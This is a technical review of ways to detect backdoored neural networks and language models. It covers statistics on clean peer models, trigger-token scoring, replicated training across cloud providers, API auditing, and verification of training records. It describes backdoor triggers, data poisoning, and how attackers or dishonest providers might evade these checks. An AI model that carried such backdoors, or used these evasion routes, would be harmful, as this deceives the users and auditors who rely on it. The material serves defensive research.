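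### A mixture model of clean weights

Clean peers did much better in an early study of face recognition. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored networks. Each backdoor let one person, the impostor, pass as another, the victim, when a trigger such as a white square or a flower appeared in the impostor's photograph. All the networks started from the same published weights. The researchers fine-tuned only the last linear layer and the normalisation layer after it, using photographs of 10,575 people, with a new random 70% of them for each network.

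The last linear layer is a 512 by 1,792 matrix of weights, which Unnervik and Marcel treat as 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers each, ignoring their order. They take these vectors from 18 of the clean networks and shorten each one to 76 numbers with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated numbers with a smaller set that keeps most of the variation, in this case 95%.

They then fit a Gaussian mixture to the shortened vectors. This describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions, or components, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data:

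p(x) = ω₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + ω₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Suppose a layer had just two vectors of one number each, and in clean networks one was always near 0 and the other near 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve fitted to all the values would peak at 5, making 5 the most typical value. A mixture of two bell curves gives a density of about 0.2 at 0 and at 10, but only 0.0000015 at 5. The detector scores a whole network by multiplying the densities of all its vectors, and classifies the network as backdoored if the product is below a threshold.

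The researchers compared twelve mixtures with between 1 and 3,000 components, using a standard criterion that favours a close fit and penalises extra components. The best-scoring mixture had 1,792 components, exactly the number of vectors in the layer. Each vector had apparently settled near the same place in every clean network, as one might expect when networks start from the same weights. But this leaves only about 18 vectors per component, very few for estimating a distribution in 76 dimensions.

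The AUC was 1.00 on the 12 remaining clean networks and the 22 backdoored ones. It was also 1.00 when the researchers read the same matrix the other way, as 512 vectors of 1,792 numbers. They did not set a threshold because that would have meant dividing the networks into three groups instead of two, leaving too few in each. Even if a threshold passed all 12 clean test networks, its actual false positive rate could still be about 20%.

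The conditions also favoured the detector. The researchers knew which layers had changed, whereas an auditor who didn't would have to fit mixtures for many layers and risk more false alarms. The researchers also gave extra weight to errors on the impostor and the victim when training the networks. A clean network has no such pair, so some of the difference the detector found may come from this weighting rather than the trigger.

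Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues later switched from analysing weights to comparing outputs in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024), partly because analysing weights may require clean models. They run two face-recognition models on the same photograph, translate one model's output into the other's coordinates, and treat disagreement as a sign of a trigger. Neither model has to be clean, provided they do not share a backdoor. But the method detects an attack only while it is happening, so it cannot show that a checkpoint is clean before use.

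### Learning what an honest update looks like

The owner of a regularly updated model can compare each new version with the previous one. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) describe a detector called MIST in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. MIST learns how much a clean update changes a model. To simulate such an update, they split the trusted training data in half, train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. They do this 15 times.

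MIST runs the model on clean test images before and after the update and records the values inside its last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns. For each class that the model predicts, it makes a histogram of these values and measures the distance between the old histogram and the new one. With ten classes, this gives ten distances, which form a vector x. The detector compares x with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the 15 honest updates:

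D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which extends the z-score to several measurements. If the ten distances varied independently, D² would be the sum of their squared z-scores. The covariance matrix corrects for distances that tend to rise and fall together. MIST flags an update when D² exceeds the 99.9th percentile of a chi-squared distribution, which is 29.6 for ten classes.

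Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on four image datasets with eight kinds of backdoor. It flagged none of the 40 clean models and missed 34 of 320 backdoored ones, 23 of them in the dataset of celebrity faces. Its average accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the best competing detector, although that detector had no clean earlier version to compare with. When the researchers added one more clean update without recalculating the normal range, MIST flagged six of the 40 clean models and its accuracy fell to 0.89. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the simulated updates as the model moves away from its original version.

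### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar uses clean peers to find out which token the suspect model has learned to react to. The method needs the base model and six clean fine-tunes of it, one as the reference and five to show the normal range. The auditor never runs the suspect, which is useful if running it might be dangerous.

In this method, ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of the clean reference. The base weights cancel, leaving the difference between what the two fine-tunes did:

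ΔW = (suspect − base) − (reference − base)

If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to a token, the matrices that read this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar measures this by multiplying ΔW by x(k), the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches the layer, and taking the length of the result:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

If a layer has several such matrices, the score is the average over them. The same change to the weights can barely affect one token and strongly affect another. For example, if ΔW has rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 2), a token represented by (1, 0) gives (0.1, 0) and scores 0.1, while a token represented by (0, 1) gives (0, 2) and scores 2.

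Earlier layers transform a token before it reaches later ones, so its starting representation is right only for the first layer. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placing each after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and averages what arrives at each layer. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect model. In a test on 12 models, this approach found the trigger word in all 12, while using the starting representations found it in eight. The attackers had left the early layers untouched in most of these models.

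Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, the scores have a correlation of 0.78, because every fine-tune tends to change the base model in similar directions and some tokens lie along them. A high score may therefore be a property of the base. To remove this effect, Khilar converts each token's score to a z-score of its own:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

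Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among clean models. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and each pair gives one score, with one model treated as the suspect and the other as the reference.

Suppose the token "the" scores 6.0 in the suspect, and in clean pairs it averages 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The token "ledger" scores 2.0 in the suspect, but in clean pairs it averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The raw score is much higher for "the", but the z-scores are 1 for "the" and 10 for "ledger". In three designs that Khilar used to develop the method, the z-scores identified the trigger every time and the raw scores never did. The clean models did not have to learn the same task as the suspect.

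The method examines ten places in the network (the attention and feed-forward matrices of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8) and scores each token by its highest z-score among them, because an average could hide a trigger visible in only one place. It skips any place where the suspect's weights are identical to the base model's, because the clean pairs provide no information about untrained matrices.

The trigger "Quartz ledger:" splits into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method scores all 49,152 tokens, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains, which in this case was "ledger". The auditor still has to work out the rest of the phrase, but can now run prompts that contain that word.

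Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. It correctly identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models with quite different designs, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 backdoored models contain only six different trigger phrases, each used in two or three training runs. The procedure also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because even that model's clean fine-tunes answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

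### How rare is a high score with only five peers?

A z-score above 13 would practically never occur by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. But the auditor has to estimate both from five peers. Five values can lie close together by luck, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives an ordinary score an extreme z-score, which will happen many times among 49,152 tokens.

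Psychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy volunteers. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of a person who tastes words, uses a test by Crawford and Howell because z-scores from small control groups make the patient seem more unusual than they are. For n controls, the test calculates

t = (x − mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has more extreme values than the normal distribution. The square root allows for the uncertainty in the mean.

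Five peers give 4 degrees of freedom, and t then exceeds 13 by chance about once in 10,000 times. Even in a clean model, about five of the 49,152 tokens would therefore exceed 13 at a single place in the network. The threshold with the same chance of being exceeded falls to 6.0 with ten peers and 4.6 with twenty, compared with 3.7 for the normal distribution.

These figures are only a guide to Khilar's scores. The ten pairs reuse the same five models, so they contain less information than ten independent comparisons. The method also raises the smallest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum, which prevents the most inflated scores. The highest score in a clean model ranged from 0.9 in one part of the network to 14.7 in another. A score of 14.7 is effectively impossible under a normal distribution but unsurprising with 4 degrees of freedom. A maximum of 0.9 among 49,152 tokens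 would be just as implausible if their scores were independent, so the scores must be correlated, and one clean model may have many extreme scores by chance while another has none.

The t distribution also assumes that clean scores are normally distributed. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* warns that skewed scores, or scores with many extreme values, raise the false positive rate further in small groups. Rank-based tests avoid this assumption, but they need more peers.

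Khilar's method identifies a trigger by ranking tokens rather than applying a fixed z-score cutoff, so a token with an extreme score by chance causes an error only if it outranks the trigger. Considering only alphabetic tokens of at least three characters removes many competitors, but would also hide a trigger made of digits or very short words. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar sets the cutoff at the highest score of any token in clean models held out of the earlier calculations. This cutoff therefore reflects the size of the vocabulary and the number of places examined. All the backdoored models exceeded it, by a factor of at least 2.2 for SmolLM2 and 1.96 for GPT-2.

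But a maximum taken from a few clean models is unreliable. At the same place in the network, the highest scores of two clean models differed by a factor of two to three. The cutoff for Qwen came from a single clean model.

Small samples cause more trouble when a detector combines several measurements. MIST estimates ten means and 55 variances and covariances from only 15 simulated updates. With the ordinary covariance matrix and normally distributed data, an honest update would exceed the 99.9% cutoff about half the time. Pasini and colleagues instead use an estimate that pulls the matrix towards a simpler one. This evidently helps, since MIST raised no false alarms after a single update. The cutoff's nominal rate of one in 1,000 is still an unreliable estimate of how often MIST will flag a clean model.

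### Correcting for a different recipe

Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their smaller updates looked suspicious because the detector subtracts a clean reference fine-tune from each model's update. Suppose clean fine-tunes at the usual rate all move the weights by about 10 units in a shared direction, plus or minus 1. Subtracting one from another leaves a difference of 1 or 2. A fine-tune at a quarter of the rate might move the weights only 2.5 units, so subtracting the reference leaves a difference of 7.5, far outside the normal range.

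Khilar corrects this by rescaling the suspect's change from the base before subtracting the reference, so that its size at each place in the network matches the median among clean fine-tunes. In the example, the 2.5 units become 10 and the difference almost disappears. Both models had exceeded the cutoff, by 5% and 6%, and fell below it after the correction. The detector still caught every backdoored model in a test with 50 suspects. One backdoored model had trained at twice the usual learning rate. Its score fell from 23 times the cutoff to 11 times, so about half of its original score came from the learning rate.

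Rescaling removes differences in overall size, but a different recipe can also change the pattern of the update. Matching the recipe, as *SilentCall* does, is safer where possible. To rule out training length as an explanation, the researchers also compared backdoored models after 199 steps with the clean one after 200. The backdoored models had still moved 1.25 to 1.95 times as far from the base. But one clean fine-tune cannot show how much clean fine-tunes vary, so the false positive rate of the study's proposed threshold, a ratio of 1.3, is unknown.

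### A trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism

Khilar reset every weight the method examines to its base-model value, and the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts. The method evidently detects something that accompanies the backdoor but isn't needed for it to work. In one Qwen model, the attacker's attempt to hide the backdoor had destroyed it, yet the trigger still ranked first. A high score is therefore good evidence that training treated a word unusually, but the auditor has to run the model to find out whether the backdoor works.

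Some of the signal may come from the model learning to read the trigger, the problem that Petrowitsch and colleagues found with their controls. Khilar guards against this with decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" that appear in training with honest answers. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" occurs in only one phrase, so the trigger's words appear more often in training. In an early experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and only the base model as the reference, "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in an "honest twin" without the backdoor, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Familiarity with the word seems to explain much of the rise, and the backdoor seems to explain the rest.

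The experiments are also narrow. The largest model in the main tests has about 0.5 billion parameters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion. All the fine-tunes learned one synthetic task, answering questions about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in one in eight training examples. The token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model, stayed frozen throughout, although a trigger might be easiest to see there. An attacker who knows which statistic the auditor uses can also train the backdoor to avoid it.

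## Third view: repeat the training and compare the copies

A model trained with a new recipe may have no clean peers, and peers trained with slightly different settings can cause false alarms, as Khilar found with the learning rate. Jia and colleagues avoid both problems by producing the peers on demand. A client paying one cloud provider to train a model sends the same short segment of training to several other providers and compares the weights they return.

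The client needs enough honest providers, and the dishonest ones must not collude. It doesn't need a labelled collection, a trusted clean model or any idea of what the attack looks like.

### An idea from software testing

The method adapts differential testing, which programmers use to find bugs when nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how a team at the computer maker DIGITAL generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Working out by hand what a random 500-line program should print is very tedious, but if one compiler gave a different result from the others, the team knew where to look. One compiler in these tests rejected the valid expression 1==1==1, and another treated 1.1 as false.

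Correct compilers can produce different results, because the C standard leaves some choices to each compiler. The team discarded test programs that broke the standard's rules, and printed decimal numbers to only a few digits so that rounding differences would not count. McKeeman also suggests measuring a compiler's quality by how often it disagrees with the majority in a million tests. The compiler's developers can then fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong.

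Randomness in training makes honest runs differ from one another more than correct compilers do. The client therefore has to find out how much honest copies usually differ before it can call any copy an outlier.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the differences between honest copies instead of measuring them. It also gives the same training job to several providers, but its software fixes the order of every arithmetic operation, so honest providers get identical results even on different hardware. Any disagreement then shows that at least one provider departed from the job, and a dispute procedure identifies which. *Verde* needs only one honest provider, whereas the method of Jia and colleagues needs more but works with ordinary training software.

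### From pairwise distances to a verdict

Jia and colleagues call their method RTTD, short for "Replicate Training To Detect". The client chooses one provider's server as the primary, which does the whole training run in stretches of k steps. The client downloads the weights after each stretch. For a few randomly chosen stretches, it also sends the starting weights and the recipe to other servers. All n servers train for k steps and return their copies.

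The client then measures the distance between every pair of copies. With 16 servers there are 120 pairs. If eight servers are honest, 28 pairs contain two honest copies, 64 contain one honest and one malicious copy, and 28 contain two malicious copies. Distances between honest copies should be similar, while distances that involve a malicious copy should vary more because each attacker plants a different backdoor.

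The client does not know which servers are honest, but it assumes that at least h are. It sorts all the pairwise distances and looks for the h(h − 1)/2 consecutive values (28 when h = 8) with the smallest variance.

Suppose there are five servers, A to E, of which A, B and C are honest, and the distances between their copies are as follows:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
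| B | | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| C | | | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| D | | | | 6.5 |

Three honest servers form three pairs, and the tightest group of three distances is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. An honest server should be about this far from each of the other two. A has distances of 1.0 and 1.1. D's two smallest distances are 2.8 and 3.0, so D is an outlier.

In general, the client takes the h − 1 of the primary server's distances that are closest to the tightest group and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare them with that group. It judges the server malicious if the p-value is below 0.01. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but the text and results make the rule clear.) The client can test the other servers in the same way.

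If the client guesses that ten servers are honest when only eight are, it looks for a group of 45 distances, at least 17 of which must involve a malicious copy. A low guess avoids this but gives the test fewer distances to compare.

### Five ways to measure distance

The simplest distance treats all the weights of each copy as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine distance between the two lists, a and b:

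distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine distance is 0 when the lists are proportional and 1 when they are at right angles. Jia and colleagues also tried matching up the hidden units of the two copies first, but it made almost no difference because the copies share their starting weights. One can also apply the cosine distance to the two copies' outputs on a set of test inputs.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares what happens inside the models. The client runs both copies on the same inputs and records the values in a hidden layer as two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting the mean of each column, it computes

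CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The order of the units has no effect. But CKA takes more computation than the other measures, and the client has to be able to read the hidden layer.

For most of their experiments, the researchers used a distance called Zest, which Jia and Papernot had introduced with other colleagues in *A Zest of LIME* (2022). A comparison of outputs depends heavily on which inputs the client chooses. Zest reduces this dependence by also examining how each model behaves around each input.

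To do this for an image, the client divides it into segments and makes many versions with some of the segments masked out at random. The model classifies each version. The client then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output for a class from the segments that were visible:

output = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is masked, so wᵢ measures how much that segment contributes. The client repeats this for every class and for a set of reference images, joins each copy's w values into one list, and takes the cosine distance between the lists.

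Suppose a picture has two segments, a stop sign and the background. For the class "stop sign", one copy has a weight of 0.8 for the sign and 0.1 for the background, and another has 0.6 and 0.3. If b is the same for both, they give the same output for the full picture, so comparing outputs would show no difference. But the Zest distance between them is about 0.06, because the second copy relies more on the background.

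The client doesn't know the trigger, so it can't include it in the reference images. Jia and colleagues argue that the backdoor should still be detectable, because learning a second task also slightly changes how a model treats ordinary inputs. In their experiments, all five distances separated honest copies from tampered ones when the attackers did not account for the method. When the server knew how the client would compare the copies, the distance between weights failed to tell them apart, but Zest still could in the tests.

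### Results with half the servers malicious

In the main experiment, the servers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object, for 200 passes through the data. The client checked a stretch of 2,000 steps, about five passes, halfway through the run. Eight honest servers followed the recipe, each with its own seed, while eight malicious servers each planted a different backdoor. The triggers ranged from a white square in the corner to a warping of the whole image too slight for people to notice.

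Some of these attacks would have lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images, revealing the tampering, so the researchers weakened them until its accuracy was similar to that of the honest copies. The weakened backdoors worked only slightly more often than chance, which should have made them harder to detect.

The experiment consisted of 15 runs with different datasets and settings, each testing 16 servers. RTTD judged 239 of the 240 servers correctly. Its one error was flagging an honest server early in training, with a p-value of 0.002. All the malicious servers had p-values below 0.001, so a cutoff of 0.001 would have judged all 240 correctly, but a cutoff chosen after seeing the results would need testing on new runs. The 240 verdicts are also somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 15 groups of servers and the same eight kinds of attack.

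Jia and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method that examines one model at a time. It missed about half of the ten backdoored models when a malicious server used a hundredth of the normal learning rate on the poisoned examples.

RTTD detects departures from the agreed training, and how well a backdoor worked made little difference to its results. For one of the attacks, the tampered copies were far from the honest ones even when the trigger worked no better than chance. In some of the runs, the starting weights already contained a backdoor, and the honest servers still passed, correctly, because they had done what the client asked. A pass therefore doesn't rule out a fault that all the copies inherited from the starting weights.

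The method needs honest copies to stay close together. At the very start of training, when the weights are random, the first few batches of examples can make honest copies diverge. RTTD classified only 74% of servers correctly at this stage, compared with about 50% for guessing. It also failed when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. The distances between honest copies then varied so much that the client could no longer identify the honest group.

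Jia and colleagues consider both limitations minor. High learning rates are mostly used early in training, and later training tends to erase a backdoor planted at that stage, which they confirmed on CIFAR-10. A client can therefore concentrate its checks on the later part of the run. The length of the stretch checked seems to matter little. At the halfway point, honest copies formed a distinct group whether they had trained for 400 steps or 4,000.

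### Why the p-values are only approximate

A cutoff of 0.01 should flag 1% of honest servers only if the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares independent measurements. The 28 honest distances are not independent because they come from only eight copies, and the same is true of Khilar's ten pairs of clean models. If one honest copy drifts a little further than the others, its distances to the other seven all rise together, and the test counts them as seven separate pieces of evidence.

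The client also uses the same distances to select the honest group and to test the servers. Because it chooses the tightest group, it may underestimate how much honest copies vary, which would make an honest server near the edge more likely to fail the test. But if the client has found the right group, the 28 distances used for comparison already include an honest server's own seven, which makes a match more likely.

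The overlap seems to have mattered more in the experiments. The p-values of honest servers averaged 0.69 when the starting weights were clean and 0.65 when they were backdoored, while a correctly calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5. This hardly affected the verdicts because honest and malicious servers were so widely separated. But a client can't infer the false positive rate from the cutoff, and would have to measure it by repeating the whole procedure with servers it knows to be honest.

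### When there are only a few servers

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test cannot return a very small p-value when it compares only a few numbers. With three honest servers, the client compares two of a server's distances with a group of three. There are ten ways to split five values into groups of two and three, and in two of them the groups' ranges do not overlap. Even an obvious outlier therefore gets a p-value of 2/10, or 0.2, which is what Jia and colleagues observed for backdoored models in a group of five servers.

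| Honest servers | Distances compared | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 with 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 with 6 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 4 with 10 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 5 with 15 | 0.0001 |

At a cutoff of 0.01, then, the test can't flag anyone unless at least five servers are honest. In practice, it took about six honest servers to get more than 95% of verdicts right. This number stayed roughly the same as the number of malicious servers grew, so the share that had to be honest fell from 75% in the smallest group to 27% in the largest.

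For smaller groups, Jia and colleagues replace the test with the MAD. They compute an anomaly index for each of the server's h − 1 closest distances, measured against the tightest group, and take the third quartile, the value that three-quarters of the indices do not exceed. If this value is greater than the largest index within the group, they judge the server malicious. The method made no mistakes with five or more servers, but they acknowledge that they chose the third quartile because it worked in these experiments and that it may not suit others.

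They also tried RTTD on a language task. Three honest and two malicious servers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to sort news articles by topic. One attacker used a few special words as the trigger, and the other used a sentence structure. RTTD classified all five servers correctly. With only three honest servers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could not have flagged the attackers at the 0.01 significance level, so this result presumably depends on the MAD or on a looser cutoff. The result also comes from a single small trial.

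Three providers are too few even for the MAD. If two are honest, only one of the three distances is between honest copies, and one distance cannot form a group. Jia and colleagues suggest sending the same job to each provider several times. They simulated three providers with five jobs each. One provider was malicious and returned the same tampered model every time. The ten honest copies formed 45 pairs. The five tampered copies formed ten pairs with a distance of zero, too few to fill a group of 45. RTTD found the honest group and detected the malicious provider.

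This worked because most of the copies were honestly trained. If two providers had colluded and returned the same tampered model ten times, the 45 distances between those copies would all have been exactly zero. The client would have mistaken those copies for the honest group and flagged the only honest provider.

### What the checks cost

The client pays for every extra copy. Checking m stretches of k steps on n servers adds m × k × (n − 1) training steps. The CIFAR-10 run had 90,000 steps, or 45 stretches of 2,000. Checking five of them adds 10,000 steps for each extra copy.

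| Copies of each checked stretch | Extra training |
|---|---|
| 3 (one from each of three providers) | 22% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 15 (five from each of three providers) | 156% |
| 16 | 167% |

The 22% figure understates the cost, because RTTD can't produce a verdict from just one copy from each of three providers. A client with only three providers would need to run about five jobs with each, as the researchers simulated, which costs almost as much as hiring 16 servers.

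Checking five of the 45 stretches also leaves most of the run unexamined. If an attacker could plant a backdoor in a single step, the chance of that step falling in a checked stretch would be m × k / T, where T is the total number of steps. Here that is 10,000 / 90,000, or 11%. An attacker who had to keep reinforcing the backdoor would be more likely to be caught. If the attacker tampered with ten stretches, the client would have a 73% chance of checking at least one of them, rising to 96% with 20 stretches. These figures assume that the comparison never misses a tampered copy.

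Jia and colleagues expect that most attackers would need to reinforce the backdoor, because models tend to lose behaviour they are no longer trained on. The attacker could avoid this by waiting until the last few stretches of training, but the primary server is not told when the run will end. A client can also use RTTD before hiring a provider, by giving all the candidates a short trial job on made-up data. This would cost less than checking the real run, but the client would have to trust that a provider who behaves well in the trial will also behave well in the real run.

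### Comparing models that generate text

Zest works only on classifiers because it needs a fixed list of classes to score. Jia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no equivalent distance for generative models. The most likely candidates come from researchers who audit APIs, the services that let customers use a model running on a provider's computers. A customer may want to know whether the provider has quietly replaced the model with a cheaper or altered version, and can usually see only the model's answers.

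Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor gives the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, collects several answers from each, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source. To compare two answers, the researchers count the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

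MMD = average similarity within set P + average similarity within set Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

Suppose one model answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the other answers "the blue car" and "a blue car". Each model's two answers match in two word positions. The four pairs that take one answer from each model match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. To test whether this value could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time.

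This test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The alterations included rounding the weights to save memory and adding a hidden watermark to the text. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, it flagged 11.

Their fine-tuning experiment supports RTTD's main assumption, that training a language model on one thing can measurably change how it handles something else. RTTD relies on this to detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on computer code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia articles. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. However, this training used ordinary data and changed the whole model, and a backdoor designed to be stealthy might leave a weaker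 trace.

A client could not simply replace Zest with this test, because it checks whether two models are identical, and honest copies of a training run are not. With enough answers, it would reject every pair. But the MMD is also a distance, so the client could use it to look for a tight group of honest copies, as RTTD does with Zest. Gao and colleagues measured it between 13 language models and found that models from the same family were usually close together. They did not try it on repeated training runs, where the differences are likely to be much smaller.

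Small differences between models are easier to measure from next-token probabilities than from generated text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" as the prompt and record the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They repeat this several times and average the results for each token, because the values fluctuate slightly between requests. The distance between two models is the average absolute difference between their averages for each token.

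They tested this on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of one commercial model would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on one large marketplace reveal these probabilities, but an RTTD client downloads the weights and can calculate them. Since one step is enough to tell two models apart, it is unclear whether honest copies would still form a tight group after 2,000 steps.

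*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for services that return only text. The auditor looks for prompts for which the model is equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. A slight change to the model can make one token more likely than the other, and the auditor sees this in the answers. The paper reports performance close to that of the best methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

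*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of harmless differences with a test that has a tolerance, ε. The test is meant to raise an alarm only if two models differ by more than ε. It works like a series of bets on whether a small neural network can tell the models apart from scores given to their answers, for example for toxicity. The stake starts at 1 and grows when the network succeeds, but on average it does not grow if the true difference is within ε. The auditor stops and raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the difference is within ε.

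The researchers removed the safety training from ten models. With the tolerance ε set to zero, the test detected almost 80% of cases even for the least altered of these models, and false alarms stayed below 5%. An RTTD client could set ε from the differences between copies it knows to be honest. But the test examines only the behaviour the auditor chooses to score, so a backdoor that left the toxicity of ordinary answers unchanged would pass a toxicity test.

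A client who has downloaded all the copies can run them on one machine with the same software, which avoids two problems with API audits. First, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD can be large even between copies of one model, because providers run it with different software. Second, dishonest providers may recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) both consider this risk.

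That option is unavailable for proprietary models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that customers who fine-tune GPT or Gemini never receive the weights and can use the fine-tuned model only through the provider's API. They therefore cannot send the starting weights to a competitor to repeat the training, and there are no independent copies to compare. The provider would have to supply evidence about its own run, for instance by answering occasional demands to replay parts of it, as *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes.

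## Fourth view: re-run the training record instead of judging outliers

If the developer kept a record of the training, an auditor can start from a recorded checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and check whether they produce the next recorded checkpoint. This tests whether the claimed training produced the weights, without peer models. An outlier test shows only whether a checkpoint is unusual, so it can flag an honest developer's model that was trained with an unusual recipe and miss a model that a careful attacker has made look ordinary.

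### What the record contains

The approach goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a disputed model. The developer saves the weights every k steps, together with the settings, a list of the examples used at each step, and hashes of those examples. A verifier loads a saved checkpoint, trains for k steps on the listed examples, and accepts the result if it is within a set tolerance of the next checkpoint. To save computing time, the verifier replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and a forger who strings unrelated checkpoints together will probably leave some large ones.

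Proof-of-learning was meant to make forging a record take at least as much computation as training the model. That much work may not deter someone who wants to hide a backdoor. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to establish what data produced the model even if the developer puts more resources into the deception than into the training, which is a harder goal. The record it uses, called a training transcript, consists of the training data, the code and settings (including the seeds), and the intermediate checkpoints.

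Each pair of neighbouring checkpoints marks the ends of a segment. To check segment i, the verifier retrains it from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, obtains weights Ŵᵢ, and compares them with the reported Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

If both runs move the weights by 10 units and finish 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02. Dividing by the distance travelled makes errors comparable between long and short segments.

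A dishonest developer could try to write a false transcript that replays correctly. The crudest way is to claim that training started at the final weights and took no steps. A subtler way is to use artificial examples designed to push the weights in whatever direction the developer needs. Choi and colleagues block both by calculating the seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single bit of one example changes both completely. The developer therefore cannot design examples to suit the starting weights, which are unknown until the dataset is final.

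### Checks that are cheaper than retraining

Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper sign that a checkpoint came from its claimed data, and found one in how language models memorise. For an example d, they define

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where the loss is the model's error. If the average held-out loss is 3.4 and the loss on d is 3.2, the memorisation is 0.2. On average, this value peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example and then fades. A verifier can look for the peak in every segment using only 1% of the examples.

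The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They found the same peak in public checkpoints of the Pythia models, and the peak was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. They then simulated several false transcripts for GPT-2.

| False transcript | Signs of it |
|---|---|
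| Joins two separate runs | A jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the join |
| Invents checkpoints by blending two real ones | No memorisation peak where one should be |
| Claims data that the developer left out (5% to 95% of a segment) | Too many examples with little memorisation |
| Hides extra data (50% more of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind) | The weights move unusually far, but memorisation looks normal |

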